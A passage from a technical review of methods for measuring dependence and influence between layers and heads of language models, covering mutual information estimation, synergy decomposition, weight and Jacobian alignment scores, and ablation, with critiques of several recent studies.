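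InfoNCE succeeded because the dependence had few dimensions. Further runs kept the total at 4 bits but spread it over 100 or 500 hidden pairs, which lowered the correlation within each pair from 0.65 to 0.23 or 0.11. With 100 pairs, InfoNCE recovered only part of the information even from about 100,000 samples, and with 500 it could not give a reliable estimate. In a simplified Gaussian model, the number of samples needed just to detect the dependence grows with the square of the number of hidden pairs. Researchers can therefore hope to measure a strong dependence between two layers if it is confined to a few directions, but they may miss the same amount of information spread over hundreds of directions.

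Foresti and colleagues compared seven estimators from three families on a wider range of problems, and no family was best on all of them. Nearest-neighbour methods were the most accurate in low dimensions and needed the least computation. Methods that train a critic coped with small samples when the true mutual information was low, but could not reach high values. Diffusion-based methods could reach high values, but they needed many samples and tended to overestimate. These weaknesses partly explain MINDE's wild results in the 500-dimensional test.

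The same benchmark shows that estimates of mutual information can change under transformations that leave its true value unchanged. With 64 dimensions on each side and a true value of 128 nats, one version of MINDE estimated about 100 nats for Gaussian data. After such a transformation gave each coordinate a uniform distribution, it estimated 50.

Compressing the data first made the estimates much more accurate in one test. The researchers paired photographs so that both images in a pair showed the same kind of object and shared nothing else, which made the true mutual information up to 2.3 nats. On raw pixels, the critic-based methods failed completely. After an image-recognition network had reduced each photograph to 16 numbers, KSG was within 0.01 nats of the truth and the critic-based methods were within 0.03. But the recognition network had presumably learned to identify the categories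 that the paired images shared. Someone comparing two layers of a language model doesn't know in advance what they share, and could easily discard it when compressing. In Abdelaleem and colleagues' test, a method that compresses each side separately found 1.6 of the 4 bits. PCA carries the same risk because it discards low-variance directions even when the other part shares them.

If the compression is fixed before the estimation, it can lower the true mutual information but not raise it. A positive estimate that holds up on held-out data and against shuffled data is therefore evidence of dependence, while an estimate near zero is only weak evidence of independence.

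### Total correlation

Mutual information handles two parts at a time. Total correlation, the summed entropies of the parts minus the entropy of the whole, which neighbor distance minimization tries to reduce, extends it to any number. For two parts this is exactly the mutual information, and for more it is zero only if all of them are independent of one another. It can be positive even when every pair is independent, as three fair coins show:

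| Three coins | Total correlation | Mutual information of any two |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| All copies of one coin | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Third is the XOR of the other two | 1 bit | 0 bits |

XOR (exclusive or) is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. In the last row, each coin has 1 bit of entropy and the three together have 2, because any two determine the third. A search through pairs of subspaces would find no dependence here, even with perfect estimates. Total correlation detects the dependence, but it doesn't show whether the parts repeat the same information or provide it only in combination.

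### Synergy

Learning one input of an XOR gives 0 bits about the output, since the output is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, but learning both gives 1 bit. That bit is synergy, information that the two inputs provide only together. The gate that multiplies a signal by −1 or 1 is the same function in other notation, which is why its influence could not be detected without also knowing the signal.

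Most cases mix synergy with other things. Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer proposed in 2010, splits the information that two sources X₁ and X₂ carry about a target Y into four amounts:

```
I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic
I(X₁; Y)     = redundant + unique to X₁
I(X₂; Y)     = redundant + unique to X₂
```

The three quantities on the left can be estimated from data, but the right has four unknowns, so we have to define one of them separately. A common choice is to define the redundant part as the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y). For XOR, both are zero, which leaves 1 bit of synergy. If X₁, X₂ and Y are copies of the same fair coin flip, the redundant part is 1 bit and the other three parts are zero.

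### A synergistic core in language models

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, applied a decomposition of this kind to models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek families. They gave each model 60 prompts, from grammar corrections to short stories, and had it write 100 tokens in response to each. At every token they recorded the length of each attention head's output vector, which gave 100 numbers per head for each prompt. In DeepSeek V2 Lite they recorded experts instead of attention heads, because it is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many alternative MLPs, called experts.

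For every pair of heads, the researchers then used integrated information decomposition, which extends the method to time series by taking the pair's own state at the next token as the target. At each of the two tokens, information can be redundant, unique to the first head, unique to the second, or synergistic, which gives 16 combinations. The researchers kept only the information that is synergistic at both tokens and the information that is redundant at both. They averaged each head's synergy and redundancy over all its partners, ranked the heads on each average, and subtracted one rank from the other.

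This score forms an arch when plotted against depth. Heads in the middle layers rank as mostly synergistic, and those in early and late layers as mostly redundant. All the model families showed similar profiles, and so did DeepSeek's experts. The researchers compare the arch to the human brain, where earlier work found redundancy in sensory and motor areas and synergy in regions associated with complex thought.

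They followed Pythia-1B through its training checkpoints to find out whether the architecture alone produces the arch. At the earliest steps there was no arch, and the scores showed no order by depth. The arch emerged gradually and then stabilised. The paper's statement that the core is absent in randomly initialised networks is based on this result, which is a useful control because the architecture stayed the same throughout. But it covers only one model. If each checkpoint wrote its own responses, as the models in the main experiment did, the text also changed during training, from near-gibberish to English. Giving every checkpoint the same text would separate the effect of training from the effect of the changing text.

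The score is also relative. Some heads must rank highest in any network, and the researchers rescaled each model's profile to run from 0 to 1. The Pythia result therefore shows that training arranged synergy and redundancy by depth, but not whether total synergy increased.

The researchers then disabled heads in order of score, starting with the most synergistic, and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved from the intact model's on the same text. In all four models tested, this changed the output more than disabling heads in random order. They also added random noise to the weights of a quarter of the heads and tested the models on competition mathematics problems. Accuracy fell most when the noise was added to the most synergistic heads and least when it was added to the most redundant ones.

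These interventions show that highly ranked heads matter to the output, but not that synergy is the reason. The highly ranked heads are mostly in the middle layers, while the randomly chosen heads come from every layer, so the difference could be due to layer instead. A fairer comparison would disable equal numbers of high- and low-ranked heads within the same layers.

### What the pairwise scores leave out

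The averaging hides how far apart the synergistic heads are, which is the most relevant information here. A head in layer 12 gets the same score whether its synergy is with its neighbours in layer 12 or with heads in layers 2 and 24. The study also treats the pairwise values as a network, and finds that the synergy network has short paths between most heads while the redundancy network splits into clusters. This is compatible with synergy reaching across the model, but it doesn't show how synergy varies with the number of layers between two heads.

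Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues represent each head only by the length of its output, which they acknowledge is a simplification. A head whose output changes direction but not length therefore looks constant.

Measuring pairs also misses synergy among larger groups. If Y is 1 when an odd number of three coins show heads, any two coins give 0 bits about Y and all three give 1 bit. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, point out that the study therefore measures only synergy between two units, and that a full decomposition becomes intractable at six or more variables. O-information, one of the substitutes they list, handles many variables at once but gives only the balance between redundancy and synergy. It is 1 bit for three copies of a coin and −1 bit for the XOR triple. Redundancy and synergy can therefore cancel in a network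 that contains both.

Researchers must also choose a definition of redundancy, and accounts differ on which one this study used. Its methods section gives Williams and Beer's original measure, which compares the sources separately for each value of the target. Riedl and Rosas, one of whom co-wrote the study, state that it used the simpler minimum rule. They add that some of the properties researchers want from such a measure are incompatible, so no definition suits every purpose.

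Both measures have a known weakness that matters for the result. Suppose two heads are independent, and each holds a random bit that stays the same from one token to the next. Each head gives 1 bit of information about the target, which is the pair's next state. The minimum rule counts this as 1 bit of redundancy, although the heads share no information. That leaves no unique information for either head, and since the pair together gives 2 bits, the remaining bit counts as synergy. Williams and Beer's measure gives the same answer. In the time-series version, the minimum rule assigns this pair 2 bits of persistent synergy and no persistent redundancy, with negative values among the other combinations to balance the sum. Independent heads with persistent states would then rank among the most synergistic in the model.

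A researcher could measure how much of the arch comes from this effect by pairing one head's series from one response with another head's series from a different response. This preserves each head's persistence but removes any interaction between the two heads. If the middle layers still scored highest, the arch would reflect how steady individual heads are at each depth.

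## Measuring alignment in weights and Jacobians

Researchers look for a route from one part of a network to another by comparing the directions that one component writes to with the directions that a later component reads from. Correlation and mutual information show that activations vary together, but not whether such a route exists. Researchers can make the comparison with the weights alone, or with Jacobians, which also depend on the text being processed. Both approaches measure geometric coupling, and both give scores above zero for random weights.

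### The composition score and its baseline

Suppose a component at layer 3 adds W₁x to the residual stream, and a component at layer 10 begins by multiplying the stream by W₂. Apart from normalisation, the earlier contribution reaches the later component as W₂W₁x. If W₂W₁ is zero, the later component can't read the earlier one directly. The composition score, from Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, measures how large this product is:

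```
composition score = ‖W₂W₁‖ / (‖W₂‖ ‖W₁‖)
```

The norms are Frobenius norms. If the two matrices are randomly oriented relative to each other, the squared score averages 1/d, because on average 1/d of a random direction's squared length lies along any given reading direction. The chance level is therefore about 1/√d, which is 0.036 for GPT-2 small (d = 768) and 0.016 for a model with d = 4,096.

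The chance level doesn't depend on the rank of the matrices, but the highest possible score does. Two rank-one matrices can reach 1. Two matrices with 64 equal singular values each, like an idealised pair of GPT-2 attention heads, reach only 1/8 = 0.125 even when every direction lines up. A score of 0.1 would therefore be close to the maximum for such heads but only a tenth of the maximum for two rank-one matrices.

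A related measure compares two *k*-dimensional subspaces without weighting their directions. If the columns of U and V are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, the overlap is

```
overlap = ‖VᵀU‖² / k
```

This is the mean squared cosine between the subspaces. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are orthogonal and k/d on average if they are random. For two 64-dimensional subspaces, the chance level is 0.083 in GPT-2 small and 0.016 when d = 4,096.

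Both measures are averages, so they can miss a narrow channel. If two idealised heads share one direction exactly and are otherwise random, the composition score rises only from 0.036 to 0.039, and the overlap from 0.083 to 0.096. Ordinary differences between heads could easily hide changes this small. Random orientation is also an easy baseline for trained weights to beat. If many components use the same few directions of the stream, most pairs will score above chance even if they have no particular relationship, so it helps to compare each pair with other pairs in the same model as well.

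### Low-rank channels in GPT-2

*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick) was an early detailed study of such channels in a language model. It started from a mechanism in GPT-2 small that earlier work had mapped. Given "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". A head in layer 3 detects that "John" has appeared before. Inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 pick up this signal and steer a "mover" head in layer 9 away from "John", so it copies "Mary" to the output.

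These heads were known to interact, but their composition scores were not reliably higher than those of random heads. The researchers therefore split up each head's weights. The product of a head's value and output matrices determines what it writes. SVD turns this product into a sum of 64 rank-one components, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one direction. In the idealised example, a component that writes to a direction the later head reads would score 0.125 on its own, well above the chance level of 0.036.

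The known connections then stood out. When paired with the mover head, one of the 64 components of an inhibition head in layer 8 scored five standard deviations above their average. The highest of 64 normally distributed scores averages about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, so selecting the highest score is unlikely to explain this result on its own. The layer 3 head reached the inhibition heads mainly through two components.

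Weights alone can't show that a channel carries information, so the researchers also edited the channel. They measured how much more the mover head attended to the correct name than to the repeated one. Removing the highest-scoring component from a single inhibition head generally reduced this difference by 7% to 14%, although editing one of the four heads alone had little effect. They also replaced a head's output with vectors of different lengths along the channel's direction. Vectors pointing one way reduced the mover head's attention to the first name in the sentence, and vectors pointing the opposite way reduced its attention to the second. This happened whatever the names were, so the channel carries a name's position rather than the name itself.

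Longer lists required more than one direction. The researchers gave the model a list of objects, repeated all but one of them in a different order, and tested whether it would supply the missing one. They varied the strengths of three inhibition components together and recorded which object the mover head attended to most. Each object had its own region in this three-dimensional subspace, but the regions became small and fragmented at around nine or ten objects. With three objects, setting the components to the region for the correct answer raised accuracy from 64% to 86%.

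These channels span one to five layers, a moderate distance in a 12-layer model. In the same study, a search for a channel from a head that attends to the previous token to an induction head (one that continues repeated patterns) found no component that stood out. That connection may use many directions at once, so a search for low-rank channels will not find every interaction.

The evidence that training builds these channels comes from Pythia-160m, a small model with public checkpoints and an inhibition head that works mainly through a single component. Adding the final model's component to earlier checkpoints strengthened inhibition, and subtracting it weakened inhibition. This method is useful for following one channel over time, but it is biased towards the final checkpoint, because an earlier version of the model could have used a different direction for the same purpose.

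The method is harder to apply to many newer models because they rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on each token's position, so the query and key matrices no longer multiply into one fixed matrix. Researchers can still compare what one head writes with what another head's value matrix reads.

### Transformer block coupling

Jacobians describe the effect of a whole layer on a particular input, which avoids the problem of analysing each matrix separately. Aubry and colleagues use them to test whether different layers of a language model act on the residual stream in similar ways. For each layer, they take the Jacobian J of what the layer adds to a token's vector, with respect to that vector at the layer's input. This excludes the skip connection, which would add the same identity matrix to every layer's Jacobian.

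To compare layer *l* with layer *l′*, they take the singular value decompositions J = USVᵀ and J′ = U′S′V′ᵀ and compute

```
A = U′ᵀ J V′
```

The entry in row *i* and column *j* of A has a concrete meaning. Feed the *j*-th input direction of layer *l′* into layer *l*, and measure how much of the result points along the *i*-th output direction of layer *l′*. If the two layers have the same singular vectors, A is diagonal and contains the singular values of J. For example, let J stretch the *x* axis by 3 and leave the *y* axis unchanged. If the singular vectors of J′ also lie along the axes, and in the same order, then

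```
A = [ 3   0 ]        if J′ is rotated by 45°:    A = [ 2   1 ]
    [ 0   1 ]                                        [ 1   2 ]
```

The off-diagonal entries in the second case show the mismatch. In practice, the comparison covers only the top *K* singular vectors of each layer, which gives a K × K matrix A_K. This reduces computation and ignores directions in which the layers have little effect.

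### What score do unaligned layers get?

The paper exists in two versions with different scores. The version for the ICLR 2025 conference uses c_K, which compares A_K with the matrix it should equal under perfect alignment, the diagonal matrix S_K of the top *K* singular values of J:

```
c_K = 1 − ‖A_K − S_K‖ / ‖S_K‖_p
```

The numerator is a Frobenius norm. The denominator uses the sum of the singular values when p = 1 and the square root of the sum of their squares when p = 2. Perfectly aligned layers score 1 with either choice, but the score for unaligned layers depends strongly on p.

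Suppose the top *K* singular vectors of one layer are all orthogonal to those of the other, so A_K is zero, and the top singular values of J all equal *s*. The numerator is then √K × s. With p = 1, the denominator is K × s, so c_K = 1 − 1/√K. At K = 10 this is 0.68, which looks like strong coupling even though the layers' top singular vectors are orthogonal. With p = 2, the denominator is also √K × s, so c_K is 0.

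The other version of the paper normalises the mismatch by dividing the size of the off-diagonal part of A by the size of the whole of A. For unaligned layers, A contains small random entries instead of exact zeros, and the diagonal entries account for an average of 1/K of the total squared size. At K = 10, the normalised mismatch is therefore about √(1 − 1/10) = 0.95.

| Score, with K = 10 | Perfectly aligned | Unaligned, equal singular values |
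|---|---|---|
| c_K with p = 1 | 1 | 0.68 |
| c_K with p = 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 − (off-diagonal part of A / all of A) | 1 | 0.05 |

The last score has a low chance level, but it ignores how strong the overlap is. If A had a single diagonal entry of 0.01 and zeros elsewhere, the score would be 1. Without the division, the problem would be worse, since the off-diagonal part is close to zero both when layers are perfectly aligned and when they share nothing.

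With p = 1, the chance level also depends on the singular values. If one of them dominates, unaligned layers score near 0 instead of 0.68. Training could therefore raise the score by making the top singular values more equal, without aligning the layers. To rule this out, a researcher can randomly rotate one layer's singular vectors, keep both sets of singular values, and recompute the score. This gives a separate chance level for each pair of layers at each checkpoint.

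### Growth during training

Aubry and colleagues found that in trained models, A had a visible diagonal with small values around it. In one example, they traced the last token of "What is the capital of France? The capital is" through layers 9 to 16 of several models. In randomly initialised versions of the models, A had a visible diagonal only when they compared a layer with itself, which produces a diagonal for any matrix.

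This control rules out the most obvious architectural explanation. Both networks have the same residual stream, normalisation and order of components, but these don't make the top singular vectors of different layers agree. The control doesn't separate the effects of learning language from those of training in general, because a network trained on shuffled text might also develop aligned layers.

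The researchers measured coupling across the checkpoints of Pythia 6.9B and 12B, using K = 10. Coupling started low and rose throughout training, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. A changing chance level could account for part of this rise, but it wouldn't produce the diagonals in A.

Coupling also became more local. Diagrams of Pythia 12B at steps 1, 4,000 and 143,000 show the strongest links forming between neighbouring layers. The average over all pairs could rise because of neighbours alone, so this pattern matters more than the average for judging distant coupling. A clearer test would plot the score against the number of layers between the two Jacobians and subtract the chance level at each distance.

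The same method can compare tokens instead of layers. In trained models, a layer's effects on different tokens' vectors had similar top directions. The top directions matched less consistently for effects that pass between tokens, and neither match appeared in untrained models. The depth result therefore probably doesn't depend on the choice of one unusual token.

Li and Papyan reported a similar alignment in image-classifying ResNets in 2023. In ResNets, however, a layer's top singular values shrink in inverse proportion to depth, whereas Aubry and colleagues found no consistent pattern across language models.

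They also trained 64 small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, with different amounts of weight decay and stochastic depth, which skips randomly chosen layers during training. More stochastic depth generally led to stronger coupling, perhaps because neighbouring layers must be able to do similar work when one is skipped. Since the architecture and data stayed the same, this is good evidence that the training method affects coupling.

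### Coupling and benchmark scores

More strongly coupled models also tend to perform better. Aubry and colleagues compared average coupling in base language models (those without fine-tuning) with the models' benchmark scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard. In a linear fit, coupling accounted for 75% of the variance in scores in one version of the paper and about 80% in the other. Parameter count, depth and width each predicted the scores less well.

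An R² of 0.8 is high, but the models were not independent samples. The set included four sizes of Pythia and four of GPT-2, all with low benchmark scores, so differences between families could produce much of the correlation. The amount of training data also varied, from 0.3 trillion tokens for Pythia to 15 trillion for Llama 3. Training longer improves benchmark scores, and the Pythia checkpoints suggest that it also increases coupling. Benchmark scores and coupling could therefore rise together without either causing the other.

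The choice of *K* can also bias the score. The comparison with an R² of 0.8 used the top tenth of the singular vectors, so *K* grew with the width of the model. With p = 1, the score for unaligned layers with equal singular values rises from 0.89 at a width of 768 to 0.97 at a width of 8,192, so wider models would look more coupled even if their layers were no better aligned. Using p = 2 removes this bias.

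Coupling still correlated with accuracy among vision transformers trained with the same amount of stochastic depth. This comparison removes several of the differences between language models, but weight decay varied and could have affected both coupling and accuracy. A stronger test would change coupling directly, for example by adding a loss term that rewards it, and then measure accuracy.

### Acting alike and feeding forward

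A compares the input directions of one layer with those of another, and does the same for their output directions. It can show that two layers do similar things to the stream, but not that the later layer reads what the earlier one writes.

The measure A can differ from how strongly one layer feeds another. Let *u*, *v* and *w* be perpendicular unit vectors, and suppose that two layers both read *v* and write *u*. By A they are perfectly coupled, but what the first layer adds doesn't affect the second, which doesn't read *u*. If the second layer instead reads *u* and writes *w*, the first feeds it as directly as possible, but A is zero.

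To find the second kind of relationship, in which an earlier layer feeds a later one, we can compare the earlier layer's output directions with the later layer's input directions using V₂ᵀU₁. This is the Jacobian version of the composition score, and the same comparison appears in the alignment theorems for deep linear networks. If each layer's output directions are the same as its own input directions, the two kinds of relationship coincide, so layers that act alike also feed each other.

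Aubry and colleagues make this assumption in a simplified model of the network. If every layer has the same Jacobian and reads and writes along the same directions, the part of the stream along a direction with singular value *s* grows by a factor of 1 + *s* per layer. With *s* = 0.1, it grows about 17-fold over 30 layers. In most of the trained models, the stream grew roughly exponentially with depth, while in untrained models it moved by roughly equal steps. This fits the assumption but only weakly supports it, because the stream could also grow exponentially if each layer added a larger vector in a new direction.

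### Residual-stream Jacobians

In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (May 2026), Fernando and Guitchounts directly measured the alignment between consecutive layers in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. They averaged each layer's Jacobian over 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text, then measured the overlap between the top 64 output directions of each layer and the top 64 input directions of the next. For OLMo, they repeated both steps at initialisation and at an intermediate checkpoint.

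| Overlap with the next layer, relative to chance | Skip connection included | Skip connection removed |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, untrained | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 1.05 | 1.2 |

In OLMo, training clearly aligned neighbouring layers. The effect was strongest in layers 6 to 14, where the overlap reached 0.09 to 0.15, against 0.016 by chance. Even at 0.15, most of what a layer writes in its top directions lies outside the next layer's top input directions. Llama showed almost no alignment, so the OLMo result may depend on that model's design or training recipe. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that adjacent layers coordinate weakly at most and use the residual stream mainly as a shared workspace.

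The results without the skip connection are more informative. With the skip included, an untrained OLMo layer is close to the identity matrix, which stretches all directions equally. Its "top" directions then depend on tiny deviations from the identity and are a poor guide to where information flows. Their overlap can be low even when the stream carries everything forward almost perfectly.

The same measurements can be used to check the assumption that layers read and write along the same directions. Fernando and Guitchounts computed the overlap between each layer's own top input and output directions. In Llama's late layers, it was about 0.55 with the skip connection. Without the skip connection, it stayed below about 0.20 in every layer, which can be well above chance but is far below the 1 that the simplified model assumes. Layers that act alike may therefore have only a weak effect on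 each other through their outputs.

The two studies are hard to compare directly, however. Fernando and Guitchounts ran each layer on a single token with no context, which removes the information that attention brings from other tokens. They also averaged the Jacobians over samples, which can cancel alignment that changes with the input. Aubry and colleagues used full prompts and individual Jacobians. Computing both A and V₂ᵀU₁ from the same Jacobians would show how much of the disagreement comes from the method.

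### A bottleneck across all layers

Overlap between neighbouring layers doesn't show how distant layers affect each other, so Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the Jacobians of successive layers, including the skip connections. The product approximates how a small change at an early layer affects the end of the network. They summarised the product by its effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions that carry most of the change. If ten directions carry equal amounts and the rest carry none, the effective rank is ten.

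In Llama, the effective rank was about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for all 32 layers, out of 4,096 dimensions. For the full depth of OLMo, it fell from about 326 at initialisation to about 42 after training, so training concentrated the long-range effect of small changes in fewer directions.

A product can be narrow even when distant layers aren't aligned with each other, because multiplying many unrelated matrices also tends to favour a few directions, especially when each matrix stretches some directions much more than others. One of the paper's controls helps to separate this effect from alignment. It rotates each layer's input and output directions together, using an independent random rotation for each layer. This preserves the layer's singular values and the angles between its input and output directions, but destroys its relationship to the other layers.

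In this calculation, the random rotations raised the effective rank from 7.1 to 16.5 in Llama and from 55.5 to 305 in OLMo. Alignment between layers therefore accounts for most of the bottleneck in OLMo but a smaller part of it in Llama, where the product of the layers is still narrow after the rotations. This agrees with the stronger overlap between neighbouring layers in OLMo. The calculation is one of the few measurements of alignment that cover the whole depth of a model, although it doesn't identify which pairs of layers are responsible.

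The paper's analysis of activations shows that untrained networks can have structure too. The researchers grouped coordinates of the stream whose activations were correlated, and tested whether these groups explained more of each Jacobian than random groups of the same sizes. They did in all 32 layers of the untrained OLMo, and the effect was stronger there than in any trained model. A second pattern did depend on training: coordinates linked to several groups were amplified more than those linked to only one. This pattern appeared in none of OLMo's 32 layers at initialisation, 14 at the intermediate checkpoint and 24 at the end.

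### Does the residual stream decouple layers?

In the other May 2026 paper, *Cross-Layer Subspace Coupling for LLM Compression*, Khilar tried to shrink a model by choosing low-dimensional subspaces for all of its layers jointly. Each subspace is both the output space of one layer's weight matrix and the input space of the next layer's. If adjacent layers pass information through shared directions, choosing the subspaces together should preserve more of what the model does than choosing them separately.

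Khilar compressed the attention output matrices of Pythia 1.4B from 2,048 dimensions to 512. Compressing the layers jointly reduced the error in the weights by 37% compared with a baseline that treated each layer separately. But the jointly compressed model was much worse at predicting text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, and it was 159 for this model, 50 for an established method that compresses each layer separately, and 12 for the original model.

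Khilar explains this by arguing that the residual stream decouples the layers when the model runs. The next layer receives the full 2,048-dimensional stream, including everything that earlier layers added, whereas the joint method assumes that it receives only what passes through the shared subspace. A single subspace fitted to two neighbouring layers therefore represents each less well, with no benefit. The measured errors in the layers' outputs support this last point, since they were three times as large for the joint method as for the separate one.

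However, the baseline behind the 37% improvement must have used worse subspaces than truncated SVD would give. Truncated SVD gives the smallest possible error for any single matrix at a given rank, so no joint method can beat it on that measure. Khilar's diagnostics suggest that the baseline took the reference subspace for each layer's output from the next layer's input directions instead of the layer's own output directions. The weight errors are therefore not evidence that neighbouring layers share directions.

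The choice of matrices also makes the experiment a poor test of coupling through the residual stream. An attention output matrix writes to the stream, but it reads the combined results of the attention heads, which have different axes. The output space of one such matrix therefore differs from the input space of the next, though both have 2,048 dimensions. Forcing them to share a subspace would probably damage the model no matter how strongly its layers were coupled. A fairer test would pair output matrices with the query, key, value or MLP input matrices of later layers, which read from the stream after normalisation.

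The general argument is still partly right. The residual stream lets a layer's output bypass the next layer, so a transformer can work well with little alignment between adjacent layers, as Llama seems to. But it also lets a layer read from a component several layers back. The inhibition channels in GPT-2 work this way, and they occupy so few directions that a measure averaged over whole layers could easily miss them.

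## Measuring influence by ablation

Ablation measures how much one part of a network depends on another. Aligned weights show only that a signal could pass between them. Researchers run the model twice on the same text, the second time with the activations of part A removed or replaced, and record how much the activations in part B change. Because the experimenter directly alters only A, any change in B is an effect of the ablation, which a correlation alone can't establish. The size of the effect depends on what replaces A's activations and on how the rest of the network responds.

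### Total and direct effects

The total effect of A on B is the whole change in B that results from changing A. The direct effect is the part that doesn't pass through any component in between. To measure it, the researcher changes A but holds all the components between A and B at their original values.

Suppose A outputs 1, a middle component M outputs twice A's value, and B outputs A + M, which is 3. Setting A to 0 reduces B to 0, so the total effect is 3. If the researcher holds M at 2, B falls only to 2, so the direct effect is 1. Now suppose M outputs -A instead. The direct effect is still 1, but the total effect is 0 because B is 0 whatever A does. A total effect of 0 therefore doesn't rule out a strong direct connection.

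### Zero, mean and resampled activations

Zero ablation replaces an activation with zero, mean ablation replaces it with its average over many texts, and resample ablation replaces it with its value on a different text. Suppose an activation is 11 on the current text and usually lies between 9 and 11, with a mean of 10. Mean ablation moves it by 1 and removes only what is specific to this text. Zero ablation moves it by 11, to a value that later layers may never have received in training. Resample ablation gives a value that occurs on real text, but that value changes with each draw, so the researcher has to average over many draws.

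Mean or resample ablation is usually better for testing whether B uses the information in A, because zero ablation also removes a constant that B may need on every text. Rushing and Nanda (2024) give an example of how zero ablation can distort results in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. They ablated a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M and recorded the logit of the correct next token (the score the model gives that token before converting scores to probabilities). Zero ablation sometimes raised this logit even on tokens where the head had been supporting the correct answer. No attention or MLP component came after the head, so only the final normalisation could have caused the rise.

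No replacement is completely natural. Even a resampled activation comes from a different text than the activations around it, and the combination may never occur in normal use.

### Skipping layers in Llama 3.1 70B

Csordás and colleagues used ablation to map the influence of each layer on every later one, mainly in the 80-layer model Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped layer *s* by passing its input straight to the next layer, which is the same as zero ablation of everything the layer adds. For each later layer *l*, they then computed

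```
‖(h(l+1) − h(l)) − (h′(l+1) − h′(l))‖ / ‖h(l+1) − h(l)‖
```

where h is the residual stream in the normal run and h′ is the stream in the run without layer *s*. If a layer normally adds (3, 4) but adds (3, 1) after the skip, the relative change is 3/5 = 0.6. The effect is a total one, because the change spreads through all the layers in between.

The texts were 10 random problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths questions. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model often changed later layers substantially. Skipping one in the second half changed the layers after it much less, although it affected the model's predictions about as much. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the later layers mostly work independently of each other, each refining the prediction of the next token.

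A variant of the experiment skipped a layer only up to a chosen token and measured changes only on the tokens after it. Skipping layers in the second half of the network had almost no effect on those later tokens, except for a few layers at the top. Llama models with 8 and 405 billion parameters gave similar results. In Qwen 3 32B, however, the early layers did not seem to use each other's results from previous tokens. Around layer 40, the model began to combine these results, and a single layer used those of many earlier ones.

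For each pair of layers, the map shows the largest change on any token of any problem. Csordás and colleagues chose the maximum because a model might use some late layers only rarely. This choice makes low values more informative than high ones. If a layer changes by 5% on 999 tokens and by 90% on one, the map shows 0.9, so a high value is little guide to typical coupling. A low value means that the effect was small on every token in the sample, but ten maths problems might not include the rare case where it is large. The maximum also tends to grow with the number of tokens, so two maps are comparable only if they cover the same number.

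All of these maps come from trained models, with no untrained control, so the experiment can't show how much of the influence in the first half comes from training. An untrained network would also show some influence, since normalisation alone makes later layers respond to a change in the stream. Even at initialisation, later layers change the stream proportionally less, which could explain part of the weak influence in the second half. That decline should be gradual, so it would not easily explain the abrupt change near the middle of Llama.

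To make a second map showing only direct effects, Csordás and colleagues subtracted layer *s*'s contribution from the input of each later layer, one layer at a time, without letting the change spread. Most of the map of effects on later tokens was dark, with a few bright spots where one layer depended strongly on a particular earlier one. They note that these pairs were not necessarily close together. This is some of the clearest evidence that distant layers of a large language model influence each other directly, as happens through the inhibition channels in GPT-2. However, the evidence is visible spots in a plot of maxima, so it doesn't show how common such pairs are or how influence changes with distance.

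### Ablating two parts at once

Two parts can also be coupled in the sense that the importance of one depends on whether the other is working. A researcher can measure this by ablating each part alone and then both together. If L is the model's loss, or any other measure of damage, the interaction is

```
L(both) − L(A) − L(B) + L(none)
```

Let L be 0 when a two-part circuit works and 1 when it fails. An OR gate works with either part alone, while an AND gate requires both. In the additive case, each part supplies half of the output.

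| | L(none) | L(A) | L(B) | L(both) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR gate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| AND gate | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Additive | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

A positive interaction suggests that the parts can replace each other, and a negative interaction suggests that they work only together. Neither shows that one part influences the other, since two heads in the same layer can form an OR gate even though neither receives the other's output. The formula is also symmetric in A and B, so it can't show the direction of any influence. If A sends a signal to B and B passes it to the output, removing either one stops the signal, and the interaction is −1, just as in an AND gate.

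Whether two parts interact can also depend on the choice of L. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, and A and B each add 2 to the logit of the correct one. The interaction measured in logits is zero. But the probability of the correct token is 98% with both parts, 88% with one and 50% with neither, so the interaction measured in lost probability is +0.28.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) extends the formula to larger sets. The damage from ablating a set of components equals the sum of their individual effects plus an interaction term for every pair, every triple and so on. For the 26 heads of the John-and-Mary circuit in GPT-2 small, that is about 67 million terms, so researchers can measure their total but not each one. The total can be large. For example, replacing the outputs of the circuit's 26 heads with those from a different prompt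 lowered the score by about 4.7, while replacing the outputs of all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68.

They also derive what controls the size of an interaction. For a single component and everything that bypasses it, including the skip connection, the interaction is

```
δMᵀ H δB
```

where δM is the change in the component's output between two prompts, δB is the change in everything that bypasses it, and H is the average curvature (matrix of second derivatives) of the rest of the network. If the network after the component is linear over the relevant range, H is zero and so is the interaction. Separate subspaces can have a similar result. Tracr is a program that compiles code into transformer weights and stores each variable in its own orthogonal subspace. In 99 of 129 such transformers, the interaction was essentially zero for every component and input pair. In the other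 30, an operation could combine the component's output with something else that had changed, which produces an interaction even though the variables are stored orthogonally.

### When patching and ablation disagree

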